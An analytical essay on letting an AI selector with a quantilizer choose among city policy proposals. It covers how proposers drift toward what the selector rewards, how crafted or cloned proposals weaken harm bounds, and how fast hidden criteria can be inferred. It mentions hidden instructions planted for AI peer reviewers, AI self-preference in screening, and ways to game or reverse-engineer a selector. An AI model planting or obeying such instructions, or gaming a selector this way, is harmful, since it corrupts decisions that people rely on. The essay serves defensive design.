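Proposers can therefore change what they write without understanding the selector. In the effort model, a consultancy that believes k is 20 when it is really 0 would waste 16 of its 20 days, and its score would fall from 44.7 to 20 along with the true value. This is drift but not gaming, because the score has not risen, and a council that checked only for suspiciously high scores would miss it.

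Mistaken beliefs do more damage when proposers share them than when some respond by adding statistics and others by adding residents' stories. The belief that an AI favours analysis seems to be widely shared. In a representative American sample, Goergen and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect depended on people's knowledge of AI or familiarity with it, although it was stronger among younger people. If most transport groups hold this belief, they may all cut passengers' accounts from their bus plans, leaving the selector unable to choose a plan that includes them, even if it would have favoured one.

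An AI can reward something few applicants think about. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) simulated résumé screening by three language models and reports that candidates whose résumés came from the same model that judged them were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than candidates with human-written résumés. An applicant who lets a popular chatbot write the résumé to save time may therefore gain a lot by accident, while one who carefully stresses analytical skills may gain nothing. The models in this simulation are now old, so the size of the advantage may have changed.

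### Hiring after tailored writing became cheap

Freelancer.com is a marketplace where workers bid for short jobs by naming a price and writing a short pitch. In April 2023 it gave members on its more expensive plans a tool that writes a pitch tailored to the job in one click. Human employers still chose whom to hire, so this is evidence about what happens when pitches become easier to craft, whoever judges them.

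*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies 5.8 million bids from the months before and after the launch, and estimates that using the tool made a pitch 1.31 standard deviations more tailored. The correlation between a tailored pitch and an employer's reply fell by 52%. It also fell for pitches written without the tool, presumably because employers could not tell which pitches were written with it. Workers who had tailored their own pitches therefore benefited less from doing so.

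Employers turned to workers' past ratings instead. The correlation between these ratings and replies rose by 22%, and Cui and colleagues warn that this shift may favour established workers over newcomers. A council that responded to crafted proposals by trusting familiar organisations could similarly put first-time proposers at a disadvantage.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used data from the same site to estimate how much employers had valued the pitches. Before language models, a pitch that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, and workers with tailored pitches were more likely to complete the job. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted completion. The paper then simulated a market in which pitches carry no information about ability, and found that employers hired the most able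 fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Those percentages come from a model in which pitches stop conveying any information. Cui and colleagues found no overall change in hiring or job completion after the tool arrived, although they consider this result preliminary. Employers may have limited the damage by adjusting quickly, since the value of tailoring fell within the first month. A fixed AI selector would keep rewarding tailored writing until someone changed it.

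AI can also improve the information that reaches a judge. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned applicants for real jobs to interviews with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. The main comparison covers 53,660 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. More of them started work and stayed, and those hired were no less productive. The AI's interviews were more consistent and brought out more information relevant to hiring. But human recruiters judged the interviews, so the experiment shows the value of having an AI ask the questions and doesn't test what happens when an AI chooses.

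### Grant applications and journal papers

In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in applications to two American research funders, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). To estimate how much of each abstract a language model had written or edited, they compared its vocabulary with that of older, human-written abstracts and of versions that a model had rewritten. The sample was 5,700 confidential submissions and 131,000 awards from 2021 to 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026).

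Qian and colleagues compared each investigator's work only with other work by the same person. Abstracts that showed more AI involvement were closer to what the agency had funded the year before. Going from low to high involvement was associated with a distinctiveness rank about 5 percentile points lower for NSF awards and about 4 lower for NIH awards. It was also associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher at NIH, but with no detectable difference at NSF.

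Human reviewers probably judged all of these applications, so the applicants were probably not adapting to an AI judge. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026), Qian says that both agencies rely on human peer review as far as the team knows. The study also doesn't prove that AI made the ideas more conventional, because researchers may use AI more for their routine projects. Still, similar writing tools could narrow the menu even if proposers never think about the selector. The case for a human menu depends on proposals staying near what people have already tried, so a move toward last year's winners might even make the menu safer, though it might also leave out unusual good ideas.

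When proposals take less effort to write, the number of proposals can also increase. WashU's *NIH Policy Notice* (2025) reports that more investigators are submitting large numbers of applications, some possibly AI-generated. NIH now accepts at most six applications a year from each investigator, according to University of Rhode Island's *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*. On a menu with equal base weights, a similar increase in submissions would have much the same effect as clones.

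A rise in submissions alone doesn't show that AI caused it. ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies* reports that one European Research Council call drew 7,710 applications, 60% more than a year earlier. A former panel member blames AI for much of the increase and says that average quality did not improve. But the council had also widened eligibility, from researchers two to seven years past their doctorate to anyone up to ten years past it.

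Cohen's *AI is flooding peer review* describes an analysis of 6,957 submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* between January 2021 and February 2026, carried out by the journal's editors. Submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT appeared, and by January 2026 their readability was 1.28 standard deviations lower than five years earlier. Papers with more AI writing were harder to read and more likely to be rejected. The whole pool of submissions had changed, but the change didn't improve their chances with reviewers, much as the captions written for ChatGPT got lower grades from ChatGPT.

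Some peer-review submissions contain hidden instructions to AI reviewers, which *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) lists among the reasons for safeguards.

The closest real case to an AI selector is a recent British funding call for cybersecurity research. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported in September that AI had eliminated half of the applications before any human saw them. *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026), also in Times Higher Education, reported that after a backlash the funder, CRANE, said it would reassess all the applications. The reassessment could show how often human and AI judgments of the same applications differ, but not how applicants would have written for a different judge.

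Other institutions will be tempted to do the same because AI judges are cheap. In the caption experiment, ChatGPT graded everything for $11.67 plus a day of work on the code, while the three students cost $6,480 and took an average of 54 hours each.

### Applying these estimates to policy proposals

No study has yet measured how people who write public policy respond when a highly capable AI chooses among their proposals and the stakes are as large as in a real policy decision. The existing estimates could therefore be too low or too high for a city's menu of policy proposals.

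Higher stakes would probably increase drift. A caption writer could earn $1 from each successful caption, while a developer might earn millions from a change in the planning rules and could hire people to study the selector. But organisations that propose policies usually sign their names to them and may have to live with the results, so they have a reason for restraint that an anonymous online worker lacks.

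Experience could change the kind of drift as well as the amount. Workers in the caption experiment finished without learning which of their captions had won, so they couldn't correct a mistaken belief about ChatGPT. A consultancy that enters a city's competition every year might lower its own score with its first guesses, then learn from the results to exploit the selector's real errors. Harmless mistakes in a one-year trial therefore wouldn't show a council that later rounds would look the same.

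Even the direction of a more capable selector's effect is hard to predict. It might be better at detecting padding than the ChatGPT model of late 2024, which would discourage padding if proposers knew it. But proposers respond to what they believe about the selector, and an AI with a reputation for brilliance might make them even more eager to sound analytical.

A city could get a better estimate by repeating the caption experiment with its own proposers. It would invite proposals for small but real awards, randomly assign each proposer to an AI or a human panel, truthfully tell them which one will decide, and then have both the AI and the panel grade every proposal. The main obstacle is recruiting enough proposers, since the city would need roughly 400 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the largest quality loss in the caption experiment.

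## Computing what a quantilizer still guarantees when some proposals are crafted

A council that can't predict how far its menu will drift can still calculate how much drift its safety guarantee can tolerate. A quantilizer's guarantee is a bound on expected harm, and the short proof of that bound shows which part of it depends on the proposers.

### The definition and the bound

Let D(a) be the probability of proposal a under the base distribution, which is 1/1,000 for each proposal on the city's housing menu. The quantilizer sorts the proposals from highest score to lowest, then goes down the list giving each a probability of D(a)/q until the total reaches 1. The last proposal to get any probability gets only what is left, and those below it get none. If q is 0.1 and the top two proposals on another menu have base probabilities of 0.04 and 0.10, the first gets 40% and the second gets the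 remaining 60%.

This is Taylor's 2016 definition, in essentially the form that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives it. Let Q(a) be the quantilizer's probability of choosing a. Then, for every proposal,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

because proposals above the cut get exactly D(a)/q, the one at the cut gets that or less, and the rest get zero. Now let h(a) be the harm that a would do if the city carried it out, where h is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over the whole menu gives

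expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under a blind draw.

The proof works for any definition of harm, so the bound covers harms that nobody on the council has thought of. Setting h to 1 for disastrous proposals and 0 for the others gives a bound on the probability of disaster. One in 1,000 of the city's honest proposals is disastrous, so with q = 0.1 the bound is 0.001/0.1 = 1%.

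This is the worst case. If the flaw has no effect on the score, the actual risk is only 0.1%, so the bound is very loose on an honest menu.

The definition leaves open how to handle ties at the cut. Carey allows any order among tied options, while *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shares the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities. Both versions satisfy the bound, but they can treat proposers differently. Suppose the selector scores in whole numbers, 60 proposals score 9 or 10, and 80 score exactly 8, leaving 40 places in the top 100 for the tied proposals. If the council breaks ties by time of submission, the earliest 40 get a 1% chance each and the other 40 get nothing, which rewards filing early. Sharing the probability gives each of the 80 a 0.5% chance.

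MIRI notes that quantilizing is already optimal among rules for drawing a proposal that limit harm in this way. A rule that gives some proposal a probability above D(a)/q breaks the bound if all the harm lies in that proposal. If no proposal may get more than that, a rule gets the highest average score by giving the best-scoring proposals the maximum probability first, which is what a quantilizer does.

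### Adding fifty crafted proposals

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 proposals are crafted and all 50 outscore every honest one. They fill half of the top 100, so the quantilizer chooses one of them with probability 50%. If crafting had no effect on the score, the probability would be 5%. In general, when crafted proposals make up a share e of the menu and all outscore the honest ones, the quantilizer chooses a crafted proposal with probability min(1, e/q).

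This does no harm if the crafted proposals are good policy. But suppose a fifth of them are disastrous, perhaps because developers have buried harmful clauses in ten of them. The 950 honest proposals are disastrous at the old rate of 1 in 1,000. The bound is now

(0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.001) / 0.1 = 0.1095, or about 11%.

The actual risk is also now close to the bound. All ten disastrous crafted proposals are in the top 100, so the actual risk is at least 10%. The bound has risen elevenfold, but the actual risk has risen about a hundredfold, from 0.1%. The actual risk rose more because the developers wrote their proposals to reach the top 100, while a proposal with an accidental flaw that doesn't affect its score lands there only a tenth of the time.

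Changing q does not solve the problem:

| q | Chance of choosing a crafted proposal | Bound on disaster, honest menu | Bound on disaster, with crafted proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 1% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 2% | 22% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 10% | 100% |

A larger q lowers the bound, but no value of q brings it back to 1%. At q = 1 the selector draws from the whole menu regardless of score, and about 1.1% of the proposals on it are disastrous.

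A council that distrusted very high scores could instead discard the top 5% and draw from the next 10%. In this example, that would exclude all 50 crafted proposals. It would also discard the 50 highest-scoring plans in a year with no crafted proposals. Proposers who learned of the rule would aim for a slightly lower score.

### How much drift the bound can absorb

The figures of 5% and one fifth are invented, and a real council wouldn't know the real ones, but it can still use the general calculation. If drift raises the probability of disaster in a blind draw by at most d, the bound rises by at most d/q. In the example, d is 0.05 × (0.2 − 0.001), or just under 0.01, so with q = 0.1 the bound rises by just under 10 percentage points.

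The council can also work backwards from the risk it would accept. If it accepts a 2% chance of disaster and keeps q = 0.1, at most 0.2% of the menu may be disastrous, which is two proposals in 1,000. The honest menu already contains about one, so the council can tolerate only one more. With q = 0.5 it could tolerate nine more, but it would be drawing from the better half of the menu instead of the best tenth, and so benefit less from the scores.

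Only changes that make disaster more likely count toward d. If all 1,000 proposers padded their forecasts by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same and d could be zero. The bound on disaster therefore doesn't protect against mediocre policy. If every proposer put most of their time into score-only work, like the consultancy in the effort model, the city would get much worse policies, but the bound would still be 1%.

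Conversely, d can rise without anyone writing a new harmful proposal. Suppose the 50 crafted proposals stay the same but half of the 950 honest proposers stop submitting. The crafted proposals are now 50 out of 525, and the quantilizer chooses one of them with 95% probability. The bound rises from 11% to about 20%.

These figures are for a single draw. If the city draws once a year for ten years, and the years are independent, a 1% bound each year allows just under a 10% chance of at least one disaster, and an 11% bound allows about 69%.

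The guarantee is weaker still for harm that comes from a combination of policies, because the factor of 1/q applies once for each draw. Suppose one year's menu includes a plan to let builders certify their own fire safety, and the next year's includes a plan to allow taller timber buildings. The city could tolerate either plan, but not both. If a blind draw had a 1% chance of picking each, it would pick both 1 time in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could have a 10% chance of picking each, and so pick both 1 time in 100. For harm that depends on ten decisions together, the factor is ten billion, so the guarantee offers no protection. A consultancy that enters every year could supply the dangerous combination one piece at a time.

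### Copies of one plan

A proposer can take over the draw by submitting clones of a plan, without changing the plan itself. Suppose 900 people submit one proposal each, and one more proposer submits 100 copies of a single plan. The copies hold a tenth of the base weight, which is exactly q. If the plan scores higher than everything else, its copies fill the top 100 places and the quantilizer is certain to choose it. The chance would have been about 1.1% with one copy, 11% with ten, and 53% with fifty.

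The theorem still holds. Each copy has a 1% chance of being selected, ten times its base probability, as the bound permits. But the copies are all the same policy, so their chances add up. If that policy is disastrous, a blind draw would carry a 10% risk of disaster, so the bound on the quantilizer's risk is ten times that, or 100%.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem for AI agents that learn from rewards. The paper calls a state of the world corrupt if the agent observes a reward there that differs from the true one. If one corrupt state appears to offer a high reward and there are many ways to reach it, an agent that draws at random from its highest-scoring plans will mostly pick plans that lead to that state. The paper's general quantilizing agent instead draws from plans that get their reward from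 different states. For a council, the equivalent is to draw among distinct policies rather than documents.

Worthless submissions can also help a proposer. Suppose the menu has 900 genuine proposals, so q = 0.1 admits the top 90, and a consultancy's plan ranks 95th. If the consultancy submits 100 blank forms, the total rises to 1,000, the cutoff moves to 100th place, and the plan gets in. A council that looked for clones only among the high scorers would miss this.

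### Giving each proposer one share

A simple remedy is to give each proposer the same base weight and divide it among their submissions. In the clone example there are 901 proposers, so each has a weight of 1/901, and each of the 100 copies gets a hundredth of that. Adding up the bound over one proposer's submissions shows that, with n proposers, each proposer's probability of winning is at most 1/(nq). Here the limit is 1.1%, however many copies they send. Submitting blank forms no longer helps either, because the forms take weight from the plan they were meant to help.

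The remedy discourages people from submitting more than one idea. If a housing charity submits two different plans and only one qualifies for selection, that plan has half the chance it would have had if submitted alone. The charity might submit only the plan it expects to score higher, and the city would lose the other. The council could avoid this by giving each proposer's full weight to their highest-scoring entry, but then a consultancy could send a hundred variants without losing any weight and let the selector find the one it overrates most.

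A cap on entries is a compromise. With 1,000 equally weighted submissions, a limit of three per proposer and q = 0.1, no proposer has more than a 3% chance of winning. A yearly limit like the NIH's limit on applications would have a similar effect on a menu.

The larger weakness of all these rules is false identities. A developer with 100 shell companies gets 100 shares, and so does one who pays 100 residents to lend their names. If the near-identical plans submitted under those names score at the top, the clone calculation applies again. Under weighting by proposer, a developer who wants extra weight has to obtain another name instead of just copying a file, but on an open web form that is almost as easy. Accepting only registered organisations and verified residents would make false names more expensive, but perhaps not enough to deter a developer when a change to the planning rules is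 worth millions. Strict checks would also put off some honest residents.

In the earlier calculation, e should therefore be the share of base weight held by crafted proposals, regardless of how many names are on them. If one developer controls 50 of 1,000 apparently separate proposers, e is 5% even if every name passes the city's checks.

### Grouping proposals by content

A council could instead group similar proposals and give each group one share, whoever wrote them. This is close to independence of clones in voting theory. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) presents that criterion as a generalization of not suffering from vote splitting. In one American election, the Democrat Charles Martin won with 116,677 votes, while two Republicans received a total of 182,442 (95,519 and 86,923). The similar candidates hurt each other's chances, whereas similar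 proposals help each other on a menu that gives every submission equal weight.

The criterion rules out both effects. Electowiki's *Independence of clone alternatives* states it in terms of chances of winning, so it is easy to apply to a random draw. If a council deletes one of a set of clones, the chance of winning must not change for any proposal outside the set. Giving each submission equal weight fails this test, but giving each group one share passes unless the quantilizer's cutoff falls inside a group.

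The hard part is deciding which proposals are clones. In voting theory, candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. This condition is hard to meet with thousands of voters, but the selector is effectively one voter, so any two neighbours in its ranking would qualify, even if one is a rent subsidy and the other a change to parking rules. The council would have to judge similarity from the content of the policies instead.

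Proposers could get around that judgment by varying their copies until the council no longer recognized them as copies. They could also use it against rivals, because the criterion protects only proposals outside the group. Suppose a landlords' association copies a charity's tenancy plan and changes one clause. If the council puts both versions in one group and divides the share equally, vote splitting recurs inside the group and halves the charity's chance.

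Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*, added a tie-breaking rule to the ranked pairs voting method so that it met the criterion in every case, rather than almost every case. But a voting rule only has to process rankings. A council also has to decide whether two policies are the same, while some proposers are trying to mislead it.

### What the theorem takes for granted

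The theorem compares the quantilizer with a blind draw from the same menu, not from the menu the city would have received if nobody had known about the selector. The theorem would still be true if every proposal on the menu were disastrous.

Carey states the missing premise. In his model, the true value of an action is its score plus a hidden part the designer failed to write down. He requires the hidden loss to average no more than some number k in the examples people provide. His reasoning is that a good teacher who leaves something out of the instructions must show it in the demonstrations. In a post from the same year, *When to use quantilization*, Carey adds that the instructions should cover the mistakes teachers often make themselves.

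Honest planners would probably satisfy this premise. Even if the selector's score omits fire safety, planners who care about it seldom propose dangerous buildings. Strategic proposers who discover the omission have an incentive to cut fire safety first, because cutting it doesn't lower their score. The menu then becomes least reliable on the features the score omits.

When the hidden part can only lower the value, the quantilizer's expected value is at least its average score minus k/q. Suppose proposals score from 0 to 100 and a disaster lowers the value by 1,000 points that the score doesn't include. Then k is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 on the honest menu and 10.95 with the 50 crafted proposals. Suppose also that the honest proposals average 50 overall, 80 in the top tenth, and 84 among the best 50, and that the crafted ones all score 100.

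| | Honest menu | Menu with 50 crafted proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Blind draw: average score | 50 | 52.5 |
| Blind draw: guaranteed value | 49 | 41.6 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1: average score | 80 | 92 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1: guaranteed value | 70 | −17.5 |

On the honest menu, the quantilizer has a much better guarantee than a blind draw. With the crafted proposals, its guarantee is much worse than a blind draw's, even though its average score has gone up. This agrees with Carey's general conclusion that quantilizing gives a better guarantee than imitating people only if some fairly common actions are much better than average. Otherwise it's best to imitate people, which here means drawing blindly from the menu.

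Carey shows that if the score can also underrate proposals without limit, only the blind draw has any guaranteed value. The bound on disaster still holds because it covers only harms. But the city could avoid every disaster and still miss a very good plan that the selector ranked too low.

Experimental results for quantilizers are mixed even without strategic behaviour. Carey tried them on three simulated tasks (driving a car up a hill, making a robot hop and playing pinball), each with a deliberately flawed reward. The people who provided the demonstrations were not competing to have theirs chosen. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better on the true goal than agents that maximized the flawed reward. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse on the other two.

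Commenters on Carey's post discuss what happens when the options are people with their own interests. One suggests that good teachers might not bother to teach to the test if they were confident of passing a fixed threshold. The reply is that drawing from teachers above a threshold works best when the amount of "counterfeit performance" among them is fixed and finite. Nobody had given a game-theoretic argument that it would be, and teachers might all exploit the measure as far as they could.

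Everitt and colleagues make a similar assumption by limiting the number of corrupt states. In their simplest model, rewards run from 0 to 1, good states are plentiful, and the agent picks at random from the states whose observed reward is above a threshold. If a share c of the states is corrupt, the best threshold in their proof keeps roughly the top √c of all states. The agent's average reward then falls short of the best possible by at most 1 − (1 − √c)². With 0.1% of states corrupt, the shortfall is at most about 0.06, while agents that simply maximize reward can do almost as badly as possible under the same conditions. With 5% corrupt, the shortfall is at most about 0.40.

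This suggests a rough rule for choosing q. In the model, the agent should keep about the top 10% of options if 1% are corrupt, and about the top 22% if 5% are corrupt. A council that expects more crafting should therefore draw from more of the menu, although it will benefit less from the scores. The rule probably understates how wide the draw should be for public policy, since a corrupt option in the model is at worst worthless, while a bad building code can kill people. The model also assumes that the agent's behavior doesn't change the share of corrupt options, but proposers could respond to a wider draw by crafting more or fewer proposals.

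None of this answers Demski and Garrabrant's question about where a trusted distribution would come from. One source might be a pool of proposals collected before anyone knew about the selector. The council could also try to verify the menu it has, but to be 95% confident that no more than 1 in 1,000 proposals is disastrous, inspectors would have to examine about 3,000 randomly chosen proposals from similar calls and find no disasters. If they could recognize disasters well enough to do that, the city would be better off having them read the 100 proposals in the draw.

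## Judging how long hidden criteria stay hidden

In the effort model, the true value of the consultancy's plan fell from 40 to 20 after the consultancy had studied the winners for several rounds. A council might hope to prevent this through opacity, which means hiding some or all of the selector's criteria from proposers. Whether opacity is worthwhile depends partly on how long it would last. In an early paper on strategic classification, Hardt and colleagues (2016) warned that a secret rule may leak and that outsiders can often learn it from its results. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) take up that warning in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* and study people who know a rule only through its past decisions.

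### What one decision reveals

Suppose the selector rates each plan on several criteria, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results. Anyone who reads the plans can work out the ratings, but the weights are secret. If the menu is public and the top scorer always wins, each decision shows that the winner scored at least as high as each of the 999 other plans. For every loser, therefore,

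sum over all criteria of weight × (winner's rating − loser's rating) ≥ 0

and one decision yields 999 such inequalities.

A small example shows how they narrow the weights. Suppose a city rates housing plans from 0 to 10 on new homes and on affordability, with weight w on new homes and 1 − w on affordability. Each menu has two plans.

| Round | Winner (homes, affordability) | Loser (homes, affordability) | Implication |
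|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 3 | 4, 6 | w ≥ 0.5 |
| 2 | 5, 8 | 6, 5 | w ≤ 0.75 |
| 3 | 8, 2 | 6, 5 | w ≥ 0.6 |

In round 3, the winner is 2 points better on homes and 3 points worse on affordability, so 2w ≥ 3(1 − w), and w is at least 0.6. After three decisions, an observer knows that w is between 0.6 and 0.75. A proposer can already conclude that an extra point for homes raises the score at least 1.5 times as much as an extra point for affordability.

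With two criteria, most of the 999 inequalities from a full menu are redundant. Each one sets either a minimum or a maximum for w, and only the highest minimum and the lowest maximum matter. If the ratings of 1,000 plans were scattered evenly and at random, all but five or six plans, on average, would lose whatever the weights. Knowing which plan won would therefore only narrow w to one of five or six ranges.

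A quantilizer reveals less. When it draws the winner from the top 100, an observer learns only that at least 900 of the 999 inequalities hold, but not which ones. Suppose the third menu above had also included a plan with ratings of 4 and 7. Beating that plan requires w ≥ 0.56, and beating the other loser requires w ≥ 0.6. If the selector draws from the top two of the three, the winner must have beaten at least one rival, so the observer can be sure only that w ≥ 0.56.

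### How many decisions an observer needs

Learning theory gives a rough estimate of how many past decisions an observer needs to predict future ones. The simplest case is a rule that accepts or rejects each proposal, as when a city publishes the list of proposals that made the top 100. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, settled how many past decisions are enough if the observer has assumed the right kind of rule. For a weighted sum with a cutoff, the number is on the order of the number of criteria divided by the error rate. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) lists the exact bound, which adds a smaller term for how confident the observer wants to be. With 20 criteria and a 5% error rate, the estimate is 20/0.05 = 400 proposals.

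One round of the city's competition would label 1,000 proposals. But a 5% error rate is a loose target when only a tenth of proposals pass, since predicting that every proposal will fail would give an error rate of only 10%. Reaching 1% takes about 2,000 proposals, or two rounds.

If the city publishes the menu and the top-scoring winner but no list, the relevant theory comes from economics. In *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014) study how to predict a shopper's purchases from their earlier ones. Their theorem covers any chooser who takes the option with the highest weighted sum. The estimated number of observations needed is again the number of criteria divided by the error rate, ignoring constants and logarithms, but each observation is now a whole decision. An observer therefore needs about 400 winners, and the 999 inequalities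 implied by each winner don't count as separate observations.

When a quantilizer draws a winner from the top 100 proposals, the observer learns that this proposal was in the top 100 but nothing certain about the others. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) restates a 2002 theorem by Liu and colleagues for this kind of evidence. If we again ignore constants and logarithms, the theorem gives the same ratio, so a 1% error rate takes about 2,000 winners and as many unlabelled proposals.

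| What the city publishes with the menu | Needed for 20 criteria | One city, one round a year | Fifty cities with the same selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 20 proposals | First round | First round |
| The list of the top 100 | 2,000 proposals (1% error) | 2 years | First round |
| The top-scoring winner | 400 winners (5% error) | 400 years | 8 years |
| A random winner from the top 100 | 2,000 winners (1% error) | 2,000 years | 40 years |

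The first row follows from algebra. Twenty published scores give twenty equations in twenty unknown weights, which have a single solution if the plans differ enough.

The table is more useful for comparing disclosures than for predicting dates. A city can't count on 400 years of secrecy, because these estimates cover the worst case and assume that observers start with no idea of the weights. Real proposers get some idea from the call for policies. If they can tell that only 5 of the 20 criteria matter much, they need to see 100 winners rather than 400. They also don't need to learn every weight. A transport group that suspects the selector overrates average waiting time needs only enough decisions to confirm that one error.

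Other assumptions make the estimates too low. An AI that reads whole documents probably doesn't use a weighted sum of 20 ratings. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* that if the true rule is not of the kind the observer assumes, the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, rather than the inverse. For many kinds of rule, this holds even if the selector always treats the same proposal the same way. The observer would then need 8,000 labelled proposals instead of 400, and would still only come within 5 percentage points of the accuracy of the best weighted sum, which may itself predict poorly. The estimates also assume that future proposals resemble past ones, which drift makes less likely.

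Proposers who can predict the AI's decision on most proposals may still be unable to exploit its rule. Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper, with six features each, to simulate applicants who learn a secret rule from past decisions. By the simple estimate, learning a rule with six features to a 5% error rate takes 120 decisions. With 128 decisions to learn from, some applicants changed their features in the right direction and others in seemingly arbitrary ones. With 1,024, most moved in the right direction, but many stopped short of approval. This is probably because people who game a cutoff change only as much as they think they must, so they end up close to it, where a small mistake about the rule is enough to change the outcome.

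A fixed rule still becomes apparent over a long enough period. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) notes that existing methods for inverse optimization, which infers an objective from the best choices it leads to, can make the average error per round shrink toward zero. In *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, Sakaue (2026) proves a stronger result for an observer who sees each menu, guesses the winner and then learns the answer. The observer's total shortfall, measured by the selector's own scores, stays below a fixed multiple of the square root of the number of criteria, however many rounds follow. This is true even if someone arranges the menus to make learning hard. But the multiple is about two million, so the theorem gives no useful estimate of when an observer will have learned the rule, and it assumes that the top scorer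 wins every time. Sakaue also lists a method with a slightly weaker guarantee that needs very little computation per round, so observers are limited mostly by how many decisions they can see.

### Cheaper ways to learn the criteria

Proposers can copy last year's winner in an afternoon, so most will never estimate the criteria's weights. A copy keeps the features that earned the score along with many that didn't, and the copier doesn't need to tell them apart. Copying works only for proposals close to past winners, so it reveals less about the criteria than inference does, but it may be enough to clear a cutoff.

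Observers also have less to work out when the decision-maker gives reasons. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) treats a truthful partial disclosure as ruling out some of the rules that people had thought possible. A decision-maker might reveal which features count, which it ignores, or which few matter most. In the housing case, a statement that new homes count for more than affordability would tell an observer that w is above 0.5, which is as much as the whole first round revealed.

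A leak exposes the criteria even faster. One former contractor with a copy of the scoring instructions can make them public in a day, and no calculation based on published decisions would have predicted the leak.

Proposers may not need a leak if they can test drafts on a public model that resembles the selector. In Balcan and colleagues' shopping model, an observer who chooses the questions can find the weights exactly, and the number of questions needed grows with the number of criteria times the length of each weight in binary digits. For 20 criteria and weights of ten binary digits, that is on the order of 200 questions, which a computer can ask in one evening.

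The council can estimate this exposure before the first round. It could have several public models score an old menu and count how many of the selector's top 100 also appear in each model's top 100. Chance alone would give about 10. If one model matched 70, hiding the selector's instructions would protect little.

### Who can afford to infer them

A consultancy that enters many cities' competitions can spread the cost of studying the selector, and it sees more varied cases than a resident who enters once. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) models people who learn a hidden rule from the results of others in their own group. In the model, each group learns only how the rule weighs the features on which its members differ. If no charity in a network has ever included a financial forecast, the network cannot learn how much weight forecasts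 get, however many results it collects.

Poor information about a hidden rule can leave an applicant worse off than no information. In one of Ghalme and colleagues' simulations, loan applicants learned about the lender's rule from decisions on their contacts in Prosper's social network. One applicant would have received a loan on her true features. But the lender had refused all but one of her contacts, so she misread the rule, changed her application and lost the loan. When applicants had seen few decisions, the lender refused about half of the good applicants it would have approved if they had known the rule.

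This suggests that secrecy favours well-resourced proposers, but Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025) find an exception in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*. In their model, everyone receives an equally noisy signal of the weights, and one group can change its features more easily than the other. If people treat the signal as exact, the group that can change more easily puts more effort into changes that don't help. In one example, the true weights are 1 and 0.5. By the paper's formula, this group does worse than the other once the noise in each weight has a standard deviation above about 0.67. If people allow for the noise, the gap between the groups is often smallest when the signal is partly informative.

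The exception depends on rich and poor proposers having equally good information. In a policy competition, richer proposers can buy records of old decisions, hire former staff and pay for time with similar models, so the usual result probably applies. Poorer proposers can pool what they know. In Germany, a public campaign asked people to donate their data to reconstruct the secret formula of the credit-scoring company SCHUFA. If charities pooled their past results in the same way, they would narrow the gap and shorten the time the criteria stay hidden.

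### What slows inference, and what it costs

Withholding the losing proposals is the most effective measure against outsiders, because someone who sees only winners can't rule out that almost anything would have won. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025) proves, under weaker assumptions than Liu and colleagues made, that no number of accepted examples makes up for having too few unlabelled ones. The paper's constants are too loose to calculate how many proposals a city would have to hide. Withholding also favours experienced proposers, who keep copies of their own losing entries. A consultancy with 150 of them has material to study that a first-time entrant lacks. It also prevents the public from checking whether the selector passed over a better plan.

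Delaying publication by two years keeps a fixed rule hidden for only two more years. During that time, outside reviewers can't find the selector's mistakes either, and a selector used by fifty cities could repeat the same mistake in 100 more decisions.

Giving coarser reasons can greatly slow inference. Suppose the true w in the housing case is 2/3, so the first winner scores 5.67. If the city publishes that figure, an observer can solve for w. If it rounds the score to 6, the observer learns only that w is between about 0.63 and 0.88. If it says only that the plan scored above 5, w could be anything over 0.5. Honest proposers also lose this precision, so a charity that wants to write a better plan next year learns less about what was wrong with this one.

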